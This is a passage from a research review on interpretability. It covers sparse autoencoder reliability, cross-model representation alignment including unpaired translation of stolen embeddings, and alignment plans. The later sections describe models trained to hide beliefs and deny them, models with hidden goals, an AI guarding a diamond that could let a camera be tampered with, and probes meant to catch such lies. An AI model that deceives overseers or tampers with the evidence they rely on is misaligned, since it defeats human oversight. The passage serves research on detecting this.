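Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable entries matter by setting groups of entries to zero. Unstable entries are active less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens versus 0.44 percent for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable entries for every stable one. Removing the unstable entries still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Many of these entries responded to word fragments or punctuation. However, losing an important but very rare concept would barely change an average over tokens.

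The unstable directions also lie in a smaller part of activation space than the stable ones, and this part is similar from run to run. A synthetic test suggests how that can happen. The researchers placed 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 spread across all directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run, but a direction they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Combinations of a few directions can represent every point in a plane, so each run can learn a different set.

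Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable entry. In GPT-2, the shared subspace is also large. Its effective dimension is roughly 450, about 60 percent of the layer's 768, so knowing that a concept lies in this subspace doesn't narrow down its location much.

### Do larger dictionaries settle on final units?

If a network had a fixed list of features, we might expect larger dictionaries to find more of them until the list was complete. Shi and colleagues describe two tests of this idea by Leask and colleagues (2025). In one, Leask's group took entries from a large SAE that resembled nothing in a smaller one and added them to it. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error fell by about 10 percent, so its dictionary had been incomplete.

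In the other test, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. This SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four for each direction, but explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions. Many entries in the large dictionary therefore seem to be combinations of simpler ones, though the test didn't examine whether GPT-2 uses the simpler parts. Two dictionaries with 3,072 entries each shared 94 percent of them, so small dictionaries may be easier to reproduce, though they leave more out.

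When a dictionary grows, one entry often splits into several more specialized ones. The split may reveal real detail, but it can also happen when there is none. Shi and colleagues cite an example by Makelov and colleagues (2025) in which the data consist of two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries has a lower loss than the best two-entry dictionary, even with unlimited data.

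A related problem is *absorption*, where a general entry fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a network stores "starts with S" along w₁ and "is the word *short*" along a perpendicular direction w₂. Its activations are w₁ for "sand" and w₁ + w₂ for "short". Two dictionaries can reconstruct both words perfectly.

| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
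| Direction of the "S" entry | w₁ | w₁ |
| Direction of the "short" entry | w₂ | w₁ + w₂ |
| Active on "sand" | "S" entry | "S" entry |
| Active on "short" | Both entries | "short" entry only |
| Penalty for "short" | 2λ | λ |

The absorbing dictionary has the lower loss even if all directions must have unit length, in which case its penalty is 1.41λ. Absorption also helps a TopK SAE, because it leaves room for another active entry.

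Chanin and colleagues (2025, reviewed by Shi and colleagues) found a case of absorption in Gemma 2 2B. An entry for words that start with S did not activate on "short". Removing a different entry, one specific to that word, sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. No other entry had a comparable effect. Because absorption lowers the loss, it could occur in the same way on every run, and agreement between runs would not reveal it.

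### When is the best dictionary the correct one?

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that when a dictionary has more entries than there are features, many solutions can have zero reconstruction error, including some that recover no true feature. For example, suppose that a gear's speed and temperature are each 0 or 1 and that a network stores them along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Consider a dictionary with three directions, all 45 degrees away from both axes:

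d₁ = (1, 1)/√2, d₂ = (1, −1)/√2 and d₃ = (−1, 1)/√2.

A ReLU encoder that uses the same three directions gives the following values.

| Active features | Values of the three entries | Sum of values | Sum with the true directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 0.71, 0.71, 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Temperature only | 0.71, 0, 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Both | 1.41, 0, 0 | 1.41 | 2 |

The reconstruction is exact every time, but no entry represents speed or temperature. A penalty on the sum of the values is lower for the true directions only if the features appear alone more than about 1.4 times as often as together, so the result depends on how sparse the features are.

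Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that a simplified SAE has a unique best solution, consisting of the true feature directions, in the limit where almost no input has more than one active feature. The result also requires that the dictionary have exactly as many entries as there are features, and that all feature directions be at least 90 degrees apart. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can satisfy the condition on angles, which is many fewer than theories of superposition allow.

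Outside this limit, an SAE can have the right directions and still give the wrong values. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, two features with values 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions. They largely cancel, so the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. A third feature, with a value of 0.5, has a direction to itself, so it wrongly appears to be the strongest.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives an identifiability theorem that doesn't require knowing the number of features in advance. The theorem still assumes that each input contains few features and that their directions are nearly perpendicular.

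Even when the best solution is correct, training may not reach it. Tang and colleagues show that an SAE can get stuck with one entry representing two features while another is never active. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder then doesn't improve it. They propose tying some entries to known feature directions, which means the search needs some labels. On synthetic data, this raised a TopK SAE's recovery of the remaining features from 84.9 to 87.6 percent.

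We can see most clearly how far training falls short when the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features, and the other three, including JumpReLU, recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. In GPT-2, JumpReLU was more stable than TopK, so the more reproducible type of SAE isn't necessarily the more accurate one.

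### How well do nearly random dictionaries score?

Researchers can't compare a dictionary with the true features of a real network, so they use indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether these tests depend on what an SAE has learned. They trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on Gemma 2 2B, but kept each decoder direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

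| Test | Fully trained | Held near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting an entry's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test changes some of the SAE's values so that the model, for example, places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

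These dictionaries were still partly learned, since a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction move by up to 37 degrees and the encoder could learn freely. The variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6 when the decoder directions were entirely fixed. The comparison shows that high scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features, but it doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing.

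Other tests separate learned dictionaries from random ones more clearly. Shi and colleagues cite a study of networks trained on chess moves, where SAEs scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a network with random weights. Linear probes, which use labels, scored 0.98 on the trained network. The SAEs had found real information about the board, though less than the probes had. Agreement between runs is also a useful check. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share collapsed when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, even though the entries could still score highly for interpretability.

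### A matching direction that never activates

An SAE's dictionary can contain a feature's direction without detecting the feature. Bal trained SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 known features in eight dimensions. For each feature, a well-trained SAE had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the feature's direction was at least 0.9, ignoring sign. But two of the matching entries were never active when their features were present, although both similarities were above 0.999.

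In both cases, the network stored two features in opposite directions, like the two features on one neuron in an earlier section. The SAE learned one entry for the pair. Its direction matched both features if we ignore the sign, but the encoder let through only positive values, so the entry responded to just one of them. Forcing the entry's value below zero turned on the other feature, with very little effect on the rest. Someone could therefore use the entry to change the other feature but not to monitor it.

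In a poorly trained SAE, 3 of the 18 matched entries were silent. Bal's higher figure, 17 of 22, comes from an earlier run and mostly counts pairs below the 0.9 threshold. In a published GPT-2 dictionary, only 7 of 83 concepts had a match even at a threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven entries was silent. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models, but checking whether an entry activates when its concept is present takes very little computation.

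### Can training make the results consistent?

One response to seed dependence is to change the training. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out that two SAEs can learn the same directions and still describe the same activations differently. For example, if a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activations (2, 1) can be written using two entries as either 2(1, 0) + (0, 1) or (1, 0) + (1, 1). They prove that the directions and values nearly agree across runs if the reconstruction is accurate, entries occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and the directions used together are close enough to perpendicular.

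They then made three cumulative changes to a TopK SAE. The table shows the entries that two SAEs both activate on the same input, as a share of all the entries that either activates. DINOv2 is an image model.

| Version | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Values can be negative | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Penalty on overlapping directions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
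| Encoder with several steps | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The full method is almost perfectly consistent on synthetic data but less consistent than the standard SAE on both real networks. It has the lowest reconstruction error on both, so Nelson and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the difficulty of optimization.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained several SAEs and built new dictionaries from the entries that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones.

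Consistency can also be trivial, since two runs with the same random seed agree perfectly whatever they find. Shi and colleagues describe a similar problem with archetypal SAEs, which had seemed especially stable. The runs had all started from the same dictionary, and the extra stability disappeared when they started independently.

### Does the answer have to be unique?

Some disagreement between dictionaries may be harmless. An SAE can cover a curved shape, such as the ring of weekdays in language models, with many entries that each respond to a small part of it. Two SAEs could divide the ring at different points and both describe it accurately. Comparing the planes that contain the ring would then make more sense than comparing individual entries, but it requires knowing which entries belong together, and SAEs don't group them.

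Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activation space, not as a complete list of the features a network uses. On this view, an entry that reliably detects legal citations is useful even if another run divides legal language differently. Researchers can test that entry directly on new text.

This reply is weaker for claims about what a network lacks. A network may represent deception even if one SAE has no entry for it. Another run might find such an entry, or a more specific entry might have absorbed it.

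## Can agreement between networks help to find an abstraction?

Locating a concept in a network can take a lot of work. If networks agree closely enough, researchers could do this work once, on a small network that is easy to study, and carry the result over to others. This is the strongest reason to expect convergence to make abstractions easier to read, and it applies even if individual neurons don't each represent a single concept. As in the gear example, someone who has located a concept in one network and knows the map to another can read the concept there too.

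Fitting such a map normally requires paired activations from both networks on the same inputs, but researchers can sometimes find the map without any pairs.

### Translation without pairs

A text-embedding model turns a passage into one vector, and passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a thief who has a database of such vectors but not the original texts or the model that produced the vectors. The thief also has a different embedding model and some unrelated texts in the same language. The paper's method, vec2vec, learns to translate the stolen vectors into the space of the thief's model.

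It does this with small networks that take vectors from either model into a common space and out again. Training pushes the translation to meet four conditions:

- Translated vectors have the same overall distribution as real ones, so that another network can't learn to tell them apart.
- A vector that goes to the other model's space and back ends up where it started.
- A vector that goes into the common space and straight back out also stays the same.
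- Translation preserves the inner products between vectors.

On one pair of models, dropping either the round-trip condition or the inner-product condition cut accuracy from 91 percent to zero.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million passages per model, with no passages shared between models, and tested it on batches of 8,192 new passages. When the two models were built on different base networks, the real vector nearest to a translation was the correct one 82 to 100 percent of the time. Standard matching algorithms scored about zero on these pairs, even though they had the correct set of target vectors to choose from.

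Three of the five models were built on the same base network, BERT. Their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation, presumably because the models had started from the same pretrained weights. This agreement is not evidence that independently trained networks converge.

### How far does the translation extend?

Accuracy between different base networks fell as the texts or models became less like the ones in the main test.

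| Test | Correct match ranked first |
|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia passages, as in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets (800 candidates) | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, a model of images and text | 0–72% |

Training vec2vec was also unreliable. Between two unrelated base networks, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80 percent accuracy in the time allowed, and the main results come from the best of several runs. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) averaged over runs instead, because someone without paired examples can't tell which run went best. On average, 41 percent of the candidates were closer to vec2vec's translation than the correct one was, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

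A simpler method does much better, so the problem was mostly vec2vec's training. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) groups each model's vectors into about 20 clusters, then pairs clusters across two models so that the similarities between clusters in one model match those in the other. It uses these pairs to fit a map that is close to a rotation. For the same five models, this method ranked the correct match first 96 to 100 percent of the time and took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. In the retest by Schnaus and colleagues, only 0.03 percent of candidates were closer than the correct one.

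These are all models of the same kind, trained to place similar texts together. Schnaus and colleagues also aligned image models with language models, using unpaired photographs and captions. With their own method, about 15 percent of candidates were still closer than the correct one, compared with 0.06 percent for CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pairs. The alignment sorted small pictures into ten categories with 47 percent accuracy, so it had found broad categories but few details. *Nature vs. Nurture* found limits to how well linear translators work even between image models.

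Similarity scores such as CKA were good predictors of which models could be aligned. But computing them requires matched inputs, so someone who has only unpaired vectors can't yet tell whether an alignment is possible.

### Moving directions between language models

A researcher who can run both networks on the same texts has all the pairs they want. Suppose they fit a linear map M from A's activations to B's and another map N from B's back to A's. Leaving out constant terms,

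h_B ≈ M h_A and h_A ≈ N h_B.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector δ to its activations. The matching vector in B is Mδ. A probe computes w · h_A, which is about w · N h_B, so the matching probe in B is Nᵀw. If the map is a rotation, both rules give the same result. But if B stores a feature at twice the scale, the steering vector has to double and the probe's weights have to halve.

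Several papers moved directions in this way, mostly between models of the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred probes from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M, and steering vectors that control the language of the response from Gemma 2 2B to 9B. Sparse autoencoders did not transfer without further training. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also steered large models with vectors from small ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted its map only to the vectors that the models use to score output words. Steering vectors moved with this map from Llama 3 1B and 3B to the 8B model had similar effects there in most cases.

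In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, which come from different model families. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts, without labels for the concepts they wanted to transfer. The table compares each transferred direction with the receiving model's own.

| Concept | Probe: above-chance performance kept | Steering: effect kept |
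|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and sentiment | 81–91% | 44–93% |
| Whether the model can answer a question | 89–96% | 30–79% |

The figures for probes somewhat overstate how well the probes transferred, because the models' own probes for truthfulness and sentiment were nearly perfect and the performance measure can't go above 1. On a scale without that ceiling, those transferred probes kept 65 to 79 percent. The maps may also have caused some of the loss in steering, because they fitted the texts about these concepts less well than neutral text.

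Sadeghi and Becker also found that, within a single model, the best direction for reading a concept was not the best one for changing it. Steering with the best truthfulness probe changed the models' answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as steering with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. Anyone who claims to have located truthfulness in one model and transferred it to another should therefore specify which direction they mean.

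Transfer saves little work for someone who already has labelled texts. They can run the new model on those texts and train a probe directly, and in these tests a probe trained this way did better than a transferred one. Transfer is more useful when the labels are no longer available, or when finding the direction took long experiments on a small network that nobody wants to repeat on a large one.

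### One dictionary for two networks

Researchers can also search several networks at once. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of both networks on the same input and rebuilds both from one list of values:

z = ReLU(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + b), ĥ_A = D_A z + c_A and ĥ_B = D_B z + c_B.

Each entry of the dictionary has one direction in A and another in B. If someone works out what an entry means in A, they get a candidate direction for the same concept in B. An entry whose direction in B has near-zero length seems to be a feature that only A has.

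A universal sparse autoencoder computes its values from one network at a time and has to rebuild the activations of all the networks from them. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that dictionary methods of this kind assume all the networks' data come from one underlying set of factors, with few active at a time.

The training objective affects how much sharing such a dictionary appears to find. Suppose a concept, when present, adds a vector of length 1 to A's activations and one of length 0.15 to B's. If the objective adds a penalty of λ per unit of reconstructed length, training shrinks both lengths by λ/2, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but never below zero. With λ = 0.4, the lengths become 0.8 and 0. The concept then seems to be missing from B, although a probe might easily detect it there.

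An objective can also create sharing. Suppose network A has a feature for snow, network B has one for pine trees, and snow and pine trees always appear together in the training photographs. Each feature has length 1. The dictionary can use one joint entry or two separate ones, and either choice reconstructs the activations perfectly.

| What the objective charges for | One joint entry | Two separate entries |
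|---|---|---|
| Length in A plus length in B | 2 | 2 |
| Length of the two directions joined into one long vector | 1.41 | 2 |
| Number of active entries | 1 | 2 |

The joint entry scores better on the second and third objectives, so snow and pine trees look like one shared feature. The first objective scores joint and separate entries equally, so it would not penalise splitting a concept that the networks really do share into two entries, one for each network. Universal sparse autoencoders have a stronger bias towards sharing, because they give less of their limited space to an entry that helps to rebuild only one network's activations.

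Photographs of snowy rooftops without any trees would expose the false match. More generally, a researcher can check a joint entry by testing its direction in each network separately, on inputs that contain only one of the candidate concepts.

### Wrong matches that fit equally well

Without pairs or labels, an alignment method can use only the shapes of the two clouds of activations. If those shapes are symmetric, several matches fit equally well.

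Suppose two networks each represent whether a statement is true and whether it is popular, as +1 or −1 along two perpendicular directions of equal scale. The statements then form four clusters at the corners of a square, which has eight symmetries, counting rotations and reflections. If half of the statements are true and half are popular, and the two properties are independent, all eight symmetries give a perfect match between the networks. One of the wrong matches pairs "true" in the first network with "popular" in the second, and another pairs "true" with "false".

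Unequal cluster sizes can help.

| True statements | Popular statements | Matches that fit perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 8 |
| 60% | 50% | 2 |
| 60% | 60% | 2 |
| 60% | 70% | 1 |

In the third row, one of the two matches is correct and the other swaps truth with popularity. Even in the last row, a method needs enough data to measure the sizes accurately.

Near-symmetries also occur in practice. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) describes a mirror-image alignment that preserves all distances and nearly preserves the distribution of activations, so without pairs it is almost impossible to distinguish from the correct alignment. In a case with weaker symmetries, the paper's method aligned two models of lung tissue trained on different cells. It found the exact partner for up to 38 percent of 10,000 new cells and the right cell type for about 90 percent.

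In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) studied symmetry inside one network. They trained small transformers to add modulo 113 in two "languages" with no symbols in common. Nothing in the training data showed which symbols stood for the same number. Addition alone doesn't determine this, because many relabellings keep every sum correct. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 1, and doubling every number gives 6 + 3 = 2, which is also correct. Modulo 113, there are 12,656 relabellings of this kind, including the one that changes nothing.

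| Training tasks | Overlap of the two languages' answer subspaces | Cosine similarity of matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.944 | 0.015 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.855 | 0.039 (0.792 for zero) |
| Addition and "which is larger?" | 0.924 | 0.843 |

With addition alone, the two languages stored their answers in nearly the same subspace, but the same number had unrelated directions in each language. Deleting the subspace found from one language destroyed addition in the other, so the network used the same subspace for both. Subtraction identifies zero, because any number minus itself is zero, and with subtraction only zero's directions aligned across the languages. Asking which number is larger rules out every wrong relabelling, and the directions for most numbers then aligned.

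This is encouraging for real concepts, which take part in many more relations than numbers do in addition. But the relations must distinguish the rival concepts from each other. A high overlap between subspaces can't show whether they do, since the network that learned only addition would have looked like a clear success by that measure.

### Where does the first label come from?

The thief in the vec2vec scenario could learn about the stolen texts from their translated vectors. For the best pairs of models, these vectors revealed information on 80 percent of a sample of 50 company emails, according to a language model acting as judge. This worked because the thief could enter any text into their own model and see which vector came out. If the thief had two stolen databases but access to neither model, vec2vec could still have aligned the vectors, but the thief would not have known what any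 of them meant. To interpret translated vectors, someone must already know which vectors go with which concepts in one of the models.

Language models have some anchors built in, since each output word has its own vector. Murphy and Brostow used 1,446 words that the models had in common to fit a rotation, which let them transfer the direction that points from "dog" to "elephant" from one model to another. The output vectors alone had a CKA of 0.64 between model families, compared with 0.78 for the word directions in late layers, so much of the agreement was already present in the output vectors, whose labels are known in advance. Murphy and Brostow could also transfer directions between language models and image classifiers trained without text, because the classifiers' output categories have names.

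For a concept such as consent, people can supply words, descriptions and judgements about particular cases. These judgements label inputs but don't identify a direction in a network, so someone still has to train a reader on labelled cases in at least one network, which has all the same difficulties as training probes. Convergence might mean that this work only has to be done in one network.

Brain recordings are an exception, because they provide the human side as vectors. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) aligned different people's responses to pictures without using pairs, with a single rotation for each person. The correct picture then ranked first 82 percent of the time. But these recordings concern what people see, and nobody has a recording in which the direction for consent is already marked.

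Agreement can't correct a bad anchor either. Suppose the true statements in a labelled set are mostly formal in style, and the probe in network A learns to detect the style. If network B learned from similar text, it probably represents style too. The probe will transfer well, and the two networks will agree on the wrong concept. Testing on informal truths and formal falsehoods would reveal the mistake, but adding a third network trained on the same text would not.

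### Looking for structures that exist in the world

Wentworth thinks interpretability has to connect what is inside a network with something outside it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* contrasts this with the easier task of reducing a network to a simpler equivalent circuit. In his 2023 exchange with critics, he argued that a circuit and an understanding of its inputs aren't enough, because a neural network is already a circuit and people still can't interpret it. Following the computation from the inputs has worked for small circuits, such as edge detectors and the waves in modular addition, but gets much harder in later layers.

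The natural latent conditions suggest what to look for instead. Suppose that a network predicts the rolls of a biased die. For a person, the bias is a natural latent of any two large batches of rolls. A researcher could look for activations that meet the same two conditions:

1. Show the network the first 100 rolls and record the candidate activations. Then do the same with the next 100 rolls. If the values nearly agree, the candidate is redundant.
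2. Check whether someone who knows the candidate's value can predict the second batch any better by also seeing the first. If not, the candidate mediates between them.

The theorems on natural latents imply that activations that pass both tests carry approximately the same information as the bias. The researcher only needs a way to divide the data into parts, not labelled examples of biased dice.

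The essay proposes this use of the conditions but doesn't report testing it on a trained network. The conditions can be used to check a candidate, but not to find one among the endless combinations of neurons. They also don't determine a basis, as with the gear's speed and temperature. Its authors expected everyday concepts such as cars and trees to require structures made of several natural latents, and they were still working out those structures.

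Once a structure passes, someone still has to identify the concept it represents. Jenner, one of the three critics, suggested finding a part of the network that carries a natural abstraction, then looking at a few training examples that activate it. If people and networks share a small, discrete set of concepts, a few examples should be enough to identify the right one. He added that this fails for an arbitrary neuron. For instance, the first neuron of network B is most active for gears that are both fast and cold. Someone who looked at a few of these gears might call the neuron a speed detector and wrongly expect it to be just as active for gears that are fast and hot.

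The examples also have to distinguish similar abstractions. "True" and "widely believed" could both be natural latents, since many independent sources carry evidence of each, and most statements that activate one will activate the other. To find out which one a direction represents, researchers need widely believed statements that they know are false.

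## Which alignment plans need both convergence and extraction?

Alignment plans differ in how much they depend on shared concepts and on extraction, which means recovering information from a network's internals. Plans that involve extraction also differ in how much evidence they need, from accessibility (an accurate reading) up to mechanistic faithfulness (an account that predicts the effects of new interventions).

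### Retargeting the search

The most demanding plan comes from Wentworth's 2022 post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. It assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, and that the AI system chooses its actions with a general-purpose search process, one that takes a goal as an input and looks for ways to achieve it. The plan has three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept for whatever people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
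2. Find the search process, including the "goal slot" from which it takes its goal.
3. Rewrite the goal slot so that it points to the concept from step 1.

For example, suppose a household robot searches for plans that will earn a high rating from its owner. Researchers would replace the rating with the robot's own concept of what the owner wants, and the robot would then use all of its planning ability to pursue that instead. Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goal its designers chose. The designers would still have to choose a goal that is safe to pursue.

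The first step needs both convergence and extraction. If the robot has no concept close to "what the owner wants", researchers have nothing suitable to use as a target. Wentworth expects that researchers will more often build a target from the system's concepts than find one ready-made, and guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values".

If the concept exists but researchers misread it, they might instead select "what the owner would approve of after seeing the result". The two concepts agree in most ordinary cases, but a strong planner could find plans that satisfy only the second. Researchers therefore need identification, which means finding the concept itself rather than something correlated with it. Wentworth doesn't consider the alignment plan robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

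Most of the discussion under the post concerned the second step. One commenter doubted that AI systems will have a search process that can be redirected, because search is slow and training rewards efficiency. A system might consider only a few plans and put most of its effort into generating them. Suppose it generates ten plans suited to its old goal, and one in a thousand such plans would also serve the new goal. Rewriting the goal affects only which of the ten it picks, and there is only about a 1 percent chance that any of them would serve the new goal. Another commenter gave the example of a chess engine, whose table of solved endgames would be useless if its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible.

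Wentworth replied that some shortcuts work for many goals. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the target, which helps the search whichever square is the target. He also pointed out that a search process can call itself to solve subproblems, so researchers should rewrite only the outermost goal. The first commenter agreed that the plan could work for a system built like this, but still expected real systems to rely more on specialized habits.

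Experiments on small networks provide some evidence for the third step. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network that had learned to walk to a piece of cheese, and found 11 channels of activations that seemed to track the cheese's position. Editing one channel to mark a different square raised the average normalized probability of the path to that square to 0.647, and editing all 11 raised it to 0.695. Moving the cheese itself raised it further, so the network must have had other mechanisms for finding cheese. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used directions found by probes to make an agent form and carry out worse plans in a box-pushing puzzle.

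The evidence from a language model is less encouraging. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to a goal square. A nonlinear probe could locate the goal to within two squares on average. But replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's actions. The actions changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. These experiments were preliminary, but they suggest that a goal can be readable without being stored in one place where someone can edit it.

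Retargeting therefore needs causal deployment as well as identification, because the edit has to change behaviour through the intended mechanism. It also needs mechanistic faithfulness, because the system will face untested situations as it pursues its new goal. Partial success is of little use for retargeting, but the first commenter noted that even weak interpretability tools could provide useful evidence in debate, where AI systems criticize each other's answers.

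### Eliciting latent knowledge

A less demanding alignment plan is to find out what the system knows without changing its goal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A predictor network forecasts what the security camera will show if the system carries out a given plan, and the system chooses the plan whose forecast looks best to people. That could be a plan in which someone steals the diamond and feeds a fake picture to the camera.

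To forecast the fake picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a *reporter* that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply training answers only for cases they understand.

The resulting reporter could be a *direct translator*, which converts what the predictor represents into human concepts, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

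| Case | Diamond | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Present | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Clumsy theft | Gone | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| Theft with a perfect fake picture | Gone | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label only the first two cases reliably. Both reporters answer those correctly, so they have the same training loss. If the training data accidentally included the third case, people would label it "Yes", and the human simulator would have the lower loss.

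Penalizing complex reporters might help, since a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. Suppose this model takes 1,000 units of complexity. If the predictor already represents objects such as diamonds, translation might take only 50 units, and the penalty would favour the direct translator. But if the predictor represents only atoms, translation might take 5,000 units, and the penalty would favour the human simulator. Convergence therefore matters even if no person looks inside the predictor, because shared concepts make honest translation simpler. The theorems on natural latents guarantee that a translation exists, but not that it is simple.

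Christiano and colleagues found counterexamples to several other penalties. One penalty applies to reporters that rely on the last things the predictor computes, on the assumption that a human simulator needs the finished video. It fails if a robber has already disabled the camera, because the reporter can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before the predictor has determined whether the robber takes it. A later proposal rewarded reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* point out that a human simulator could use this state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible.

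### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels are the problem, one alternative is to search for truth without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Each question appears twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". If a probe gives these versions the probabilities p₊ and p₋, its loss is

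(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either of them is 0.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that many properties besides truth pass this test. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Setting p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h then makes both terms zero for every question.

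The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does in language models. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about movie reviews. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the search's accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance, and many of its runs separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly instead. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the search found her opinion. Simpler methods, such as clustering, made similar mistakes. These methods seem to find whichever feature is most prominent.

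Labels would rule out "Banana", but they can't separate truth from another property that always agrees with it in the training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game in which a language model is supposed to tell a secret bit to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either one.

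Jayabahu measured these probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. In conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A second probe, trained on labelled conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's failure wasn't evidence that the model had hidden the truth. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may only have read a copy of the bit, since the prompt stated it. More importantly, nobody could supply the equivalent labels for a theft that people can't detect.

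### Do lie detectors work on lies that nobody can check?

A reader trained on easy cases might still generalize correctly. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested this in *Did you lie?* by training 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. The models' written reasoning showed that they still held the hidden belief. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models that lied because a prompt told them to, where guessing scores 0.5. On the trained liars, this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

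Later the same year, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS* with larger probes and about 163,000 training transcripts. The falsehoods in these transcripts contradicted something earlier in the text or a well-known fact, so people could label them without knowing anything about the model. The researchers then tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight.

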